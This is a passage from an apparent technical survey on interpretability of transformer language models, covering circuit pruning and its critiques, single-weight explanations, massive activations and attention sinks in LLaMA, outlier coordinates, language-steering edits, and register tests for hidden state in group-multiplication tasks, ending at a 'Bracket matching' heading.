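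One task was to complete sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Drori then changed the correct answers to nonsense, with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. There is no reason to think the full model had learned this rule, so pruning can build a new function out of existing parts by choosing which ones to freeze.

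In the circuit for the real pronoun task, the important attention head gave every token equal weight, while in the full model the same head attended strongly to the name. The pruned version worked because it kept only value channels that were strongly active on names and almost inactive on other tokens.

Pruning also changed what some write nodes represent. In another task, the sentence mentions two people and ends with a pronoun for the first, as in "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". In the pruned model, coordinate 244 of the layer-1 attention delta encoded the first person's gender at the last token and lowered the logit of "him" accordingly. In the full model, its value at that token didn't depend on the first name, so patching it between runs that differ only in that name should do nothing.

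Pruning on the same task can produce a circuit that follows the wrong rule. Drori pruned on sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so the model could find the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun a mean probability of 0.81 on same-gender sentences, so it must have used something close to that rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting points, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near 0 on same-gender sentences.

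The final normalisation may be part of the problem. Removing nodes shrinks the residual state, which the normalisation then scales up, so even a small contribution towards the right answer can determine the output. When Drori fixed the scaling at its values from the full model, the circuits became much larger. Fixing it improved their behaviour on same-gender sentences in one model but made it worse in a smaller one. One reader of the post suggested a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which of the discarded nodes to ablate. A circuit that works only because the effects of many ablations cancel out would fail this test.

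Drori's replication differs from the original study in an important way, setting discarded nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later suggested that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would require about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Drori's criticism concerns the pruning method, not the sparse models themselves.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness: their circuits do not fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing. This standard requires that activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable, and that a node outside the circuit can take any value it has on other text without harming the result. The circuits met the first requirement only on some tasks, and the second was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

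However, the circuits for quotes and brackets are supported by more than pruning. The constant-query test and the activations of coordinate 83 cover ordinary code, and Gao and colleagues predicted the dilution attack from the circuit before it succeeded on the full model. The criticism applies more strongly to the account of variable tracking, which rests mainly on inspection of the pruned circuit.

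The measured overlap between two models' circuits can depend on how the circuits are compared. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse models to predict the next step of proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They then compared circuits from a dense model and one with 75 percent of its weights at zero. The overlap between groups of connections was low and sometimes close to chance. The overlap between the ten highest-scoring attention heads was much higher, but it fell sharply when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random. Some of the agreement had come from the fixed order in which the software listed tied heads. Some conclusions were more stable, such as which training conditions produced larger circuits.

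### Explaining single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description can predict where a single MLP weight matters, without pruning the model. They set one weight to zero in the full model, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and gave the passages containing them to a language model. It wrote candidate rules as short Python functions, such as one that is true when the current token is "import" or "from".

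To test a rule f, they removed the weight everywhere except at the positions where f is true, and then did the reverse. Let L₀ be the normal loss, L₋ the loss without the weight, and L_f the loss when the weight is present only where f is true. The share of the damage that the rule undoes is:

R(f) = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L₋ − L₀)

The score is the smaller of R(f) and 1 − R(not f). Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule is true leaves an increase of 0.0001, R(f) is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0008, R(not f) is 0.2, and the score is 0.8. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required a score of at least 0.75 and rejected rules that were true for more than half of all tokens, since a rule that is almost always true would score high without explaining anything.

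The tests covered the sparse code model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and the dense model Pythia-70m. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight passed only if its average score over ten further samples of text was reliably high.

| Model | Same text as the rule | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
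| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects on the loss passed the strictest test. The pass rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same. These experiments change one weight at a time and leave the rest of the network intact, so Drori's objections to pruning don't apply. Most nonzero weights failed the strictest test even in the sparse models.

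Single weights can also have narrower roles than the neurons they feed. One neuron in the sparse code model is active mainly on numbers. Its nine input weights have separate rules, including ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Each input weight connects one residual coordinate to the neuron, so patching the whole neuron would mix these cases.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also give an example from the first MLP in which neuron 863 responds to double quotes and neuron 2790 to single quotes. In the circuit described earlier, neuron 985 responds to any quote and neuron 460 distinguishes its type. The two examples presumably come from different models that Gao and colleagues trained. If so, sparse training encourages compact representations of a variable but doesn't determine which neurons represent it or how it is split among them.

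Another weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to predict a closing quote while a string is still open. When the rules could refer only to the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quote token looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When they could also refer to the previous eight tokens, the best score rose to 0.83. A weight with a simple purpose could therefore still count as unexplained if that purpose depends on text further back, such as a list that opened 50 tokens earlier.

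## Outlier coordinates in ordinary language models

In ordinary language models, a few residual coordinates take values thousands of times larger than their neighbours, and setting these values to zero ruins the model. This is unexpected because nothing forces an ordinary model to keep a variable in one coordinate, as sparse weights tend to, so no coordinate should matter more than a random direction.

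### Why some coordinates stand out

Elhage and colleagues called a coordinate an outlier if its size ever exceeded 6. In their 200-million-parameter model, with 1,280 residual coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers over a test batch of about 131,000 tokens.

They also used a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. Kurtosis describes how heavy the tails of a set of numbers are. For a state with d entries xᵢ, mean μ and standard deviation σ:

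kurtosis = (1/d) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

If a model stored its variables along random directions, the entries of its states should look like draws from a bell curve, which have a kurtosis of 3. A single entry of 20 among 1,279 ordinary draws with a standard deviation of 1 raises the kurtosis to about 74. The real states had a kurtosis far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the outliers are specific to the model's own coordinates.

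Two possible causes failed their tests. Standard normalisation treats coordinates individually, but a version that doesn't do so left the tails at least as heavy. The other suspect was rounding. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, which might make it useful to keep large variables in separate coordinates. Elhage and colleagues trained models with a fixed random rotation at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the stream:

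- When all layers shared one rotation, the stream's kurtosis fell to 3, but the layers' inputs, once rotated back, still had heavy tails.
- When every read and write had its own rotation, the layers' inputs had only slight tails.

Both models performed as well as the ordinary one, so a model doesn't need outliers to work well. Outliers seem to arise when many layers compute in the same coordinates during training. This made the Adam training algorithm the most likely cause, and the later comparison of models trained with and without Adam supports that.

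### A few enormous values

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a more extreme case in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-7B, only two of the 4,096 residual-stream coordinates, 1415 and 2533, take enormous values, and only at the first token and at the first period or newline. The table gives the two largest values in three models.

| Model | Coordinates | Two largest values | Median size of all values | Tokens |
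|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415 and 2533 | 2,557 and −1,507 on average | 0.2 | The first token and the first period or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100 and 4743 | −1,278 and −788 on average | 0.4 | The first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070 and 3398 | About 7,100 and 5,300 in size | 0.3 | The first token, punctuation and some words such as "and" |

These massive activations differ from the outliers that earlier work described, which are large at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outliers of the earlier kind in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in the 13B model, none of them in a massive coordinate. The evidence about Adam may therefore not explain massive activations.

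To find out what the values do, they overwrote them at the layer where the values first appear and let the rest of the model recompute. One edit set the values to zero, and the other set them to their average over 100 texts. The table gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and average accuracy on five sets of questions.

| Edit | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
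|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to the average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

In LLaMA2-7B, the edit changes at most four numbers, two coordinates at each of two tokens. Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero did no harm.

### Why this looks like a flag

The results are consistent with these values acting as an on/off flag. Each token has either enormous values or values near zero in the same coordinates. Setting the enormous values to zero turns the flag off, and the model's performance collapses. Replacing them with their average removes the small variation between texts, about 5 percent in LLaMA2-7B and 1 percent in the 13B model, and has almost no effect. The model therefore depends on the values being enormous but not on their exact size.

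Normalisation helps explain why the size matters so little. In one LLaMA2-7B state, the four massive activations had sizes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The first two presumably belong to one token and the last two to the other, because the ratio within each pair is about 1.7. Each layer first divides a token's state by its root mean square, which these two entries almost entirely determine. For the first pair, it is:

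√((2,622² + 1,547²) / 4,096) ≈ 47.6

Dividing by this gives sizes of about 55 and 33. The second pair has a root mean square of 14.6 and also ends up at about 55 and 33. A typical entry of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004 in the first case and 0.014 in the second. So, apart from the learned scale of each coordinate, the next layer receives nearly the same vector from both tokens, even though one had outlier values three times as large.

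Activation patching can't show the effect of anything the two prompts share, which here usually includes the flag. If the base prompt begins with "Paris" and the source prompt with "Rome", the flag is on at the first token in both runs, so patching the two coordinates from one run into the other should have almost no effect.

A prompt pair that varies the flag would have to change which token is flagged. In LLaMA2-7B, the same position could hold the first period in the source prompt and the second period in the base prompt. Patching the two coordinates at that position should make the model treat the base prompt's second period as a flagged token. Zeroing them doesn't test this, because the first token is flagged in nearly every text, so the model almost never encounters a first token without the flag.

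### The MLP that writes it

The enormous values appear in a single step, after layer 1 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 3 in the 13B model, counting from zero. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced them to single weights in the output matrix of an early MLP. This matrix has a row for each residual coordinate and a column for each neuron. In LLaMA2-7B, the weight is in row 2533 and column 7890 of layer 1, so it controls how much neuron 7890 adds to coordinate 2533. In LLaMA2-13B, it is in row 4743 of layer 3. Both rows match the coordinates that Sun, Chen and colleagues had found.

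Yu and colleagues tested the effect of such a "super weight" in the original Llama-7B:

| Edit | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Remove the super weight | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| Remove 7,000 other very large weights | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Remove the super weight, restore the massive activation | 50.09% | 721 |

Removing the weight cut the massive activation by 75 percent and made the model favour common function words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent. Without the weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0 percent.

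The last row separates the activation's effect from that of the weight that creates it. Restoring the activation recovered a little over 40 percent of the lost accuracy but left the model very poor at predicting text. Yu and colleagues conclude that the massive activation is only part of what the weight does. The weight also affects coordinate 3968 at all the other tokens, and restoring the massive activation doesn't undo the changes there.

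The layer-1 MLP of LLaMA2-7B also combined the pieces of split words in the word-assembly experiments. Its delta contains a nearly constant flag at the first token and something specific to the word at the end of a split word, so a patch of this MLP tests very different things depending on the position.

### What sets off the MLP

Llama and many other recent models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the MLP's normalised input h:

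nⱼ = SiLU(gⱼ · h) × (uⱼ · h)

Here gⱼ and uⱼ are learned vectors, and SiLU(z) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to 0 when z is large and negative. Suppose one input coordinate has a large positive value x. If g and u are the neuron's weights for that coordinate, and g is positive, then:

nⱼ ≈ x² g u

The neuron grows with the square of the coordinate, so doubling x makes its output about four times as large.

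In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that each of six models has one input coordinate that plays this role. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it is coordinate 894 at the input to the layer-1 MLP. In one example of random tokens, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the others. This coordinate acts almost entirely through one neuron, whose output weights are concentrated on the massive coordinates. In LLaMA2-7B, coordinate 310 acts mainly through two neurons, one of which is neuron 7890, the source of the super weight.

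To test whether a large value in coordinate 894 is enough to produce massive activations, they gave the MLP of LLaMA-3.2-1B random inputs with the largest value moved into that coordinate. The output had massive activations, the largest about 400. Moving the largest value into coordinate 0 or 1742 instead did not produce them.

An earlier explanation relied on a direction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that in LLaMA2-7B the MLP's output in each massive coordinate k is roughly:

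output[k] ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

where s is a unit vector that the massive coordinates nearly share. One trigger therefore sets them all off together, which explains why their ratios hardly change. The formula assumes that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged at these tokens. Mao and colleagues checked this in their six models. In LLaMA2-7B, the vectors before and after SiLU had a cosine similarity of 0.97, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B it was 0.23, and only LLaMA2-7B came close to meeting the assumption. For that model, the two accounts could both be right if the trigger direction lies mostly along coordinate 310.

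The first token triggers the MLP because it can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt and moves its state towards the trigger. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each vocabulary item of seven models in the first position, and in every model over 98 percent produced massive activations. Periods and newlines behave similarly because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers. In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead emphasise that first and later tokens reach their large values in different ways.

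Once written, the values stay in the stream because middle layers add only small amounts to the same coordinates. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that the affected states keep a stable direction after this step. Near the end of the network, a few late layers write values of similar size and opposite sign that cancel them. In LLaMA2-7B, the MLP in layer 30, the second-to-last layer, does this. Its huge delta at the first token therefore cancels the earlier values, and the size doesn't mean that the MLP is computing something about the first word.

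### How the flag affects attention

After the massive activations appear, attention heads direct most of their weight to the flagged tokens. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. In a LLaMA2-7B run on "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the flagged tokens are "Summer" and the first period. Sun, Chen and colleagues split the attention output at each position into the part copied from these two tokens and the part copied from all others:

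output = Σ_flagged αᵢvᵢ + Σ_others αᵢvᵢ

The first sum was nearly identical at every position and similar across prompts. The heads therefore add a nearly constant vector, much like the bias term in a linear layer. They can also put less weight on the other tokens when those have little to contribute.

Mao and colleagues edited the flag by changing its trigger, coordinate 894, at the first token of LLaMA-3.2-1B. On ten ordinary sentences, they set this coordinate to a range of values before the layer-1 MLP and measured the average share of attention that the first token received in the next layer. The share was 0.89 without the edit and stayed near 0.89 for all values down to −2.5. It fell to about 0.46 at −7.5, and the massive activations disappeared at strongly negative values.

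The abrupt change supports the idea of a two-valued flag, but the threshold is odd because giving the first token a value around 0 or 1, as other tokens have in this coordinate, did not reduce its share of attention. Other parts of the first token's state must also help to make it a sink, so coordinate 894 can override the flag but doesn't determine it alone. The lower figure of 0.46 makes the remaining sink look stronger than it is, because the first position can only attend to itself. Even with perfectly even attention in a ten-token sentence, the first token would receive a share of 0.29.

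### Sinks without enormous values

If the massive activations serve to create a constant term, a model with a built-in one shouldn't need them. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models to test this. They gave each attention head an extra learned key and value that belong to no token. This model had the same perplexity as an ordinary GPT-2 (3.04) and no massive activations. Most of the attention went to the extra key. Adding only a constant vector to the attention output did not remove the massive activations, nor did an extra key and value fixed at zero.

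Other changes remove the enormous values but keep the sinks on ordinary tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying one design choice at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each layer, as in Llama | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
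| Before and after each layer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| After each layer, and on queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function applied to each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Normalising a layer's output limits how much one delta can add, so no single MLP can write a value in the thousands. The first token still becomes an attention sink by other means. Activation size also varied without a matching change in the sinks. Training without weight decay, which normally keeps weights small, raised the largest activation to 12,275 but lowered the sink ratio to 33.8 percent.

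So the enormous value is one way of marking a token as a sink. Whether a model has a coordinate like 2533 depends partly on its normalisation. A model without one may still mark sinks, with a signal spread over a direction or with ordinary values in several coordinates.

These experiments don't explain why training makes the activations so large when smaller ones would do. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that sinks concentrate the training gradients on the same few tokens, and that massive activations reduce these gradients. This is plausible because normalisation divides by the size of the state, so a larger state shrinks the gradients passing back through it. Weakening the gradients in attention's value pathway suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place. A version that changed only the backward pass had a similar effect, which is good evidence that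 gradients are involved.

### Reading a label from one coordinate

The flag is nearly constant, so it says little about the content of a text. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, make a stronger claim about outlier coordinates, which they define as those with at least five times the average variance. They fine-tuned eight small models on five yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. For each model, they took the coordinate x with the highest variance in the sentence representation and tried to predict the label from it alone:

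label = 1 if x > μ + ε, otherwise 0

Here μ is the coordinate's average over 500 training sentences, and ε is an adjustment chosen on training data. The rule could also work in the opposite direction. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five tasks.

| Model | Full model | One coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.90% | 79.66% |
| ALBERT | 85.38% | 80.13% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.69% | 75.02% |
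| RoBERTa | 88.17% | 71.21% |
| BERT | 83.58% | 69.43% |

In GPT-2, a single coordinate performs nearly as well as the full model, with a difference of less than 0.1 percentage points on film reviews. Results for other models varied greatly between tasks. In Pythia-410M, one coordinate matched the full model exactly at judging whether a sentence answers a question, but scored 47.66 percent, below chance, at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

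The highest-variance coordinate doesn't always predict the label best. On the question-answering task, a threshold on BERT's largest outlier lost more than a fifth of the accuracy, while a threshold on its fifth-largest lost less than 1 percent. The label can therefore be read from several coordinates.

Rudman and colleagues show that the label can be read from a single outlier coordinate. They also say that the coordinate's value drives the model's decisions, but they never edited the coordinate to test this. If several coordinates hold copies of the label, the classifier might depend on the others rather than the one with the highest variance. Swapping only this coordinate between a positive and a negative review would test whether the classifier depends on it.

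Fine-tuning also limits what we can conclude from the results about the original models. Most of the outlier coordinates existed before fine-tuning, and in GPT-2 the three largest were the same on every task. Fine-tuning may then have encoded the label in coordinates that already varied a lot. In that case, the results wouldn't show that the original model used those coordinates for anything similar.

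### Coordinates that change the output language

*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* includes the missing step, an edit, but changes hundreds of coordinates at once. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) starts from the finding that Llama 2 represents much of its content in an English-like form in the middle layers and converts it to the target language later. It looks for the coordinates that change most during the conversion, using only 50 sentences, in one of two ways:

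1. With text in the target language alone, it compares the average state in a middle layer with the average state in the last layer.
2. With translated pairs, it compares the last-layer averages for English and for the target language.

It keeps the 400 coordinates with the largest differences, about a tenth of the 4,096 in Llama2-7B. During a run on an English prompt, it then overwrites each of these coordinates i in one middle layer:

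h′[i] = α μ[i]

Here μ is the last-layer average for the target language, and α sets the strength of the edit. The prompt asks for a translation into "a target language" without naming one, so the edit has to supply the language.

With the first method, Llama2-7B wrote in the intended language 91.1 percent of the time, averaged over French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, compared with 72.3 percent for the better of two methods that edit MLP neurons. When the output was in the right language, however, the neuron-editing method gave better translations, scoring 21.8 against 18.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Editing more coordinates made the model switch languages more reliably but made the translations worse. In Aya23-8B, the first method produced the intended language only 55.6 percent of the time.

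The edit changes the language of the output, which is causal evidence, but it doesn't show that each of the 400 coordinates carries the language. The first selection method never compares two languages, so it will also pick coordinates that change between the middle and last layers in any language. The overlap between lists fits this concern. Two random sets of 400 would share about 39 coordinates, but the French and Japanese lists share 88, and the Chinese and Japanese lists share 193. Some of the overlap could reflect real similarities between languages, which would explain why Chinese and Japanese share the most. Overwriting coordinates selected the same way from English text would help separate the two explanations.

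The two selection methods agree on 44.6 percent of the coordinates when each picks 400 and on 77.6 percent when each picks 50. The edit still works with 50, though less well, so a smaller core of coordinates probably produces much of the effect. These results don't show that any single coordinate determines the language. The edit also changes the whole residual state, so it doesn't identify which layer's delta wrote the language there. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) instead controls the output language of LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B with sparse autoencoders, whose features are directions that need not line up with coordinates.

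## State tracking and bracket matching: variables in a few directions, and one found only through attention

An edit that makes a model answer in Japanese shows that the edited coordinates can push the output toward Japanese, but not that the model stores a value there that later layers read and compute with. Testing for such a value requires a task in which changing it has a predictable effect at the next step.

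### A state with a hidden bit

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, built such a task from groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for multiplying any two of them, in which every element has an inverse. They used two groups of eight elements:

- Q8, the quaternion group, contains 1, i, j, k and their negatives, with i² = j² = k² = −1 and ij = k, but ji = −k.
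- D8, the dihedral group, contains the four rotations and four reflections that map a square onto itself.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of up to six moves and write down the state after each one. Every state has a hidden bit and a visible part that takes one of four values. In Q8, the visible part is the letter (1, i, j or k) and the hidden bit is the sign. Multiplying i and j gives the letter k in either order, so the letter depends only on which moves occurred. The sign also depends on their order. In D8, the hidden bit separates two states that differ by a half-turn.

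The rule for updating the hidden bit is an XOR:

next hidden bit = current hidden bit XOR f(visible part, move)

The function f is 0 or 1 and follows from the multiplication table. For example, i·j = k keeps the sign, while i·i = −1 flips it. The model therefore has to carry one bit from step to step and combine it with the move, much as the small XOR network combined its two inputs.

### The register test

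A register is a place in the activations whose value later computation reads and updates according to the rules of the task. To test for one, Shih and colleagues edited the residual state entering layer 12, at the token that gives the hidden bit of the current state:

z′ = z + Π(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

Here z is the residual state, s is the true state of the task, and s̃ is s with its hidden bit flipped. The vectors μ(s) and μ(s̃) are the averages of the residual state over other prompts in states s and s̃. The projection Π keeps only the part of their difference that lies along chosen directions. The printed token stays the same.

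Suppose the model has written the state j in Q8, and the edit changes its internal value to −j. What should happen next depends on the move:

| Next move | Next state without the edit | Next state if the model uses the edit |
|---|---|---|
| i | k (plus) | −k (minus) |
| j | −1 (minus) | 1 (plus) |

An edit that only made the model favour "minus" would give the wrong answer in the second row, so the test distinguishes a changed state from a changed answer.

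After the edit, the model wrote the hidden bit that follows from the edited state in 80 percent of cases in Q8 and 91 percent in D8. Editing random directions produced that bit in about 2 percent of cases. Shih and colleagues then kept the edited state and swapped the move, using cases where the two moves lead to different bits. The model preferred the bit for the actual move by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8.

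The prompt lists all the moves before the model starts writing states, so an activation copied from a source run might already contain that run's next state. Shih and colleagues also tested for this by copying activations whose continuation in the source run conflicted with the move in the base run. The model followed the base run's move in 80 percent of cases in Q8 and 90 percent in D8.

The hidden bit was perfectly decodable at the edited token in all three versions of the model, since the bit is the token printed there. But the versions differed in their causal use of the bit. The edit worked only in the model trained to write every state. The original model, without fine-tuning, and a version trained to give only the final state stayed at chance. The experiment also worked in Mistral-7B, with success rates of 93 and 94 percent.

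These tests gave the model a correct list of states up to the edit. When the model generated the list itself, Shih and colleagues kept only the runs that were correct up to that point, 46 percent in Q8 and 77 percent in D8. In those runs, the next hidden bit followed the edited state 66 percent of the time in Q8, below the 70 percent threshold they had set in advance, and 90 percent of the time in D8. The final answers agreed with the edited state 72 percent of the time in Q8 and 85 percent in D8.

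### One stored bit, several routes

The rank of an edit is the number of directions it can change. The residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, but the effect reached full strength at rank one in Q8 and rank two in D8. Editing only the direction along which the D8 averages varied most made the model favour the original next state, while editing everything except that direction still worked. How much the averages vary along a direction is thus a poor guide to whether the model uses it.

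The main experiments allowed 16 directions, taken from the differences between the averages for the two hidden bits. As described, there is one difference for each visible value, so the differences span at most four directions, which already contain the whole edit. A control that edits only outside those directions changes almost nothing, so its failure is weak evidence that the register is compact. The experiments that varied the rank are better evidence.

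To find what reads the register, Shih and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions in one layer at a time. They measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the edited next state over the original one. In Q8, blocking one connection in layer 22, from the hidden-bit token to the position that predicts the next hidden bit, reduced the preference by 94 percent, from 0.595 to 0.035. Blocking any other candidate reduced it by at most 15 percent.

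In D8, blocking the same connection removed only 24 percent. Blocking four connections together removed 68.7 percent, averaged over ten sets of prompts. Three of the four, in layers 22, 23 and 25, carry the hidden bit, and the one in layer 19 carries the move. Blocking the layer-23 connection alone lowered the preference by only 0.07, but leaving it out of the blocked set reduced the set's effect by 0.26. Random sets of four connections had a median effect of 0.06, compared with 0.53 for the chosen set.

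A variable can be stored in one direction and still have a distributed update, because any number of heads in later layers can read that direction, each through its own matrices, and pass on part of its value. We can measure how compactly the model stores the variable by counting the directions we have to edit, and how concentrated its use is by counting the connections we have to block.

Suppose four attention layers read a one-bit register and each contributes a quarter of the change in the answer. Patching any one of their deltas would give a recovery of 0.25, even though the variable is a single number. Low recoveries from single deltas are therefore not evidence that a variable occupies many directions.

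The experiment also does not show which MLPs or heads compute the XOR. It tested attention connections and groups of fine-tuned weight changes, not individual MLP deltas. It does not identify a delta that writes the register either, because the hidden bit enters the residual stream with the token's embedding.

### Steering without a register

Shih and colleagues compared the register edit with a common form of steering, which adds a multiple of a function vector to the residual state. A function vector is the average output of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. In Q8, this steering produced the intended next hidden bit in 64 percent of held-out cases, not far below the register edit, but it changed the state in a largely different way. The added vector was 2.2 times as large as the register edit, its median cosine similarity to that edit was 0.25, and at most 13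 percent of its squared length lay in the register's directions.

They also tested whether effective steering recreates a state the model normally produces. The source prompt contained ten correct examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations. The base prompt contained the same examples with the answers shuffled. In the table, 1 is the effect of copying the source run's state at the last position after every layer from the chosen one onward.

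| Edit at the chosen layer only | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the source state | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add the function vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Add the function vector at its effective strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |

At the strength where it worked, the vector was 77 times as long as the median difference between the two runs in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, an equally long function vector for a different task worked at least as well (0.67), so the direction was not specific to the task. Llama did respond selectively to the right vector.

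The one-layer copy may have failed because of the choice of layer. Shih and colleagues added the vectors at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, but the heads that supply them are in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama. The last position may not yet have received the information about the task that early. The result shows that effective steering need not resemble the natural state at the same layer, but it doesn't rule out that the model forms a state for the task later.

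### Without written states, transformers lose the hidden bit

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small models from scratch to predict the running product after every move, without feeding the earlier products back to them. Each sequence had 100 moves, drawn at random from the whole group. On Q8 and D8 (which the paper calls D4), four-layer transformers identified the visible part more than 99.9 percent of the time at positions 17 to 100, but they got the full state right only about half the time, so they were guessing the hidden bit.

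Zhang and Li describe the states that a model cannot tell apart as a coset, one of the equal-sized classes into which a subgroup divides all the states. In the group A4, for example, each class contains four states. The model found the right class 99.96 percent of the time and the right state 24.98 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among the four states in the class. Zhang and Li proved that when moves are drawn uniformly from a finite group, a predictor that ignores their order can do no better in the long run than this kind of guessing. Writing down each state makes the task much easier, because each step then depends only on the previous state and the current move.

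They also ran a form of the register test. In the final residual state, usually one to four directions separate the classes. In 39 of 40 trained models, swapping the values along these directions between two runs changed the current prediction to the source run's class in 93 to 100 percent of cases. But when they copied the whole state at one position after the second-to-last layer, later predictions hardly changed. At the next position, the median model followed the source run's state in 0.9 percent of cases and the original run's in 97 percent.

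These transformers therefore don't seem to update a register at one position and pass it on. But a swap at a single position would miss a state spread over several positions, and in some models the swap did not reliably change even the current prediction.

Zhang and Li found different behavior in recurrent networks, which carry a state vector from each step to the next. They studied six networks on A5, a group of 60 elements, at a stage of training when the networks distinguished 20 classes of three states. Copying the source's values along three directions, or seven in two of the networks, transferred its class. Over the next 50 steps, 90.0 to 99.9 percent of predictions matched the result of applying the remaining moves to the transferred class. When a new move arrived, the class means moved almost exactly by rotation, but individual states did not.

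### A direction for a count

Another of their tasks shows a direction with the right effects that is still not a cleanly isolated variable. The state has three coordinates, x, y and z, all starting at 0, and there are four moves:

- a adds 1 to x, and its inverse subtracts 1.
- b adds 1 to y and adds the current x to z, and its inverse subtracts 1 and x.

The sequences aab, aba and baa all end with x = 2 and y = 1, but z is 2, 1 and 0 respectively. Updating z at each b requires the number of a's minus the number of inverse a's before it. Three four-layer transformers predicted all three coordinates correctly about 98 percent of the time at positions 17 to 100. For each model, a single linear readout recovered x from the states after the second block, with an R² above 0.99 at all sampled positions from 16 on.

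Zhang and Li then looked for the count in the first attention layer. They fitted how the outputs of its four heads, before the output matrix combines them into the delta, change when the earlier count rises by one. The fit accounted for y, z, the current move, and the total number of a's and inverse a's. Adding the fitted direction raised the predicted z when the current move was b, lowered it when the move was the inverse of b, and had little effect on average when the move was a or its inverse. These effects match the signs in the rule for z. When they added the direction at two positions at once, the result differed from the sum of the separate effects by at most 0.30.

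Other tests show that the direction is not an exact copy of the count. An injection meant to raise x by 2 changed the predicted x by 0.001, 0.179 and 0.001 in the three models. The second-layer MLP gave a similar result. Its output contains a readable estimate of the amount that the current b should add to z, and swapping the MLP's input between runs changed this estimate. But transferring only the fitted direction for that amount in the MLP delta changed the predicted z by less than 0.03 percent of the expected shift.

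By contrast, replacing the third attention layer's keys and values at the same position produced 64 to 91 percent of the expected shift. These vectors contain more than the count, so the patch shows that the information passes through this layer's attention but does not identify the variable involved.

### Bracket matching

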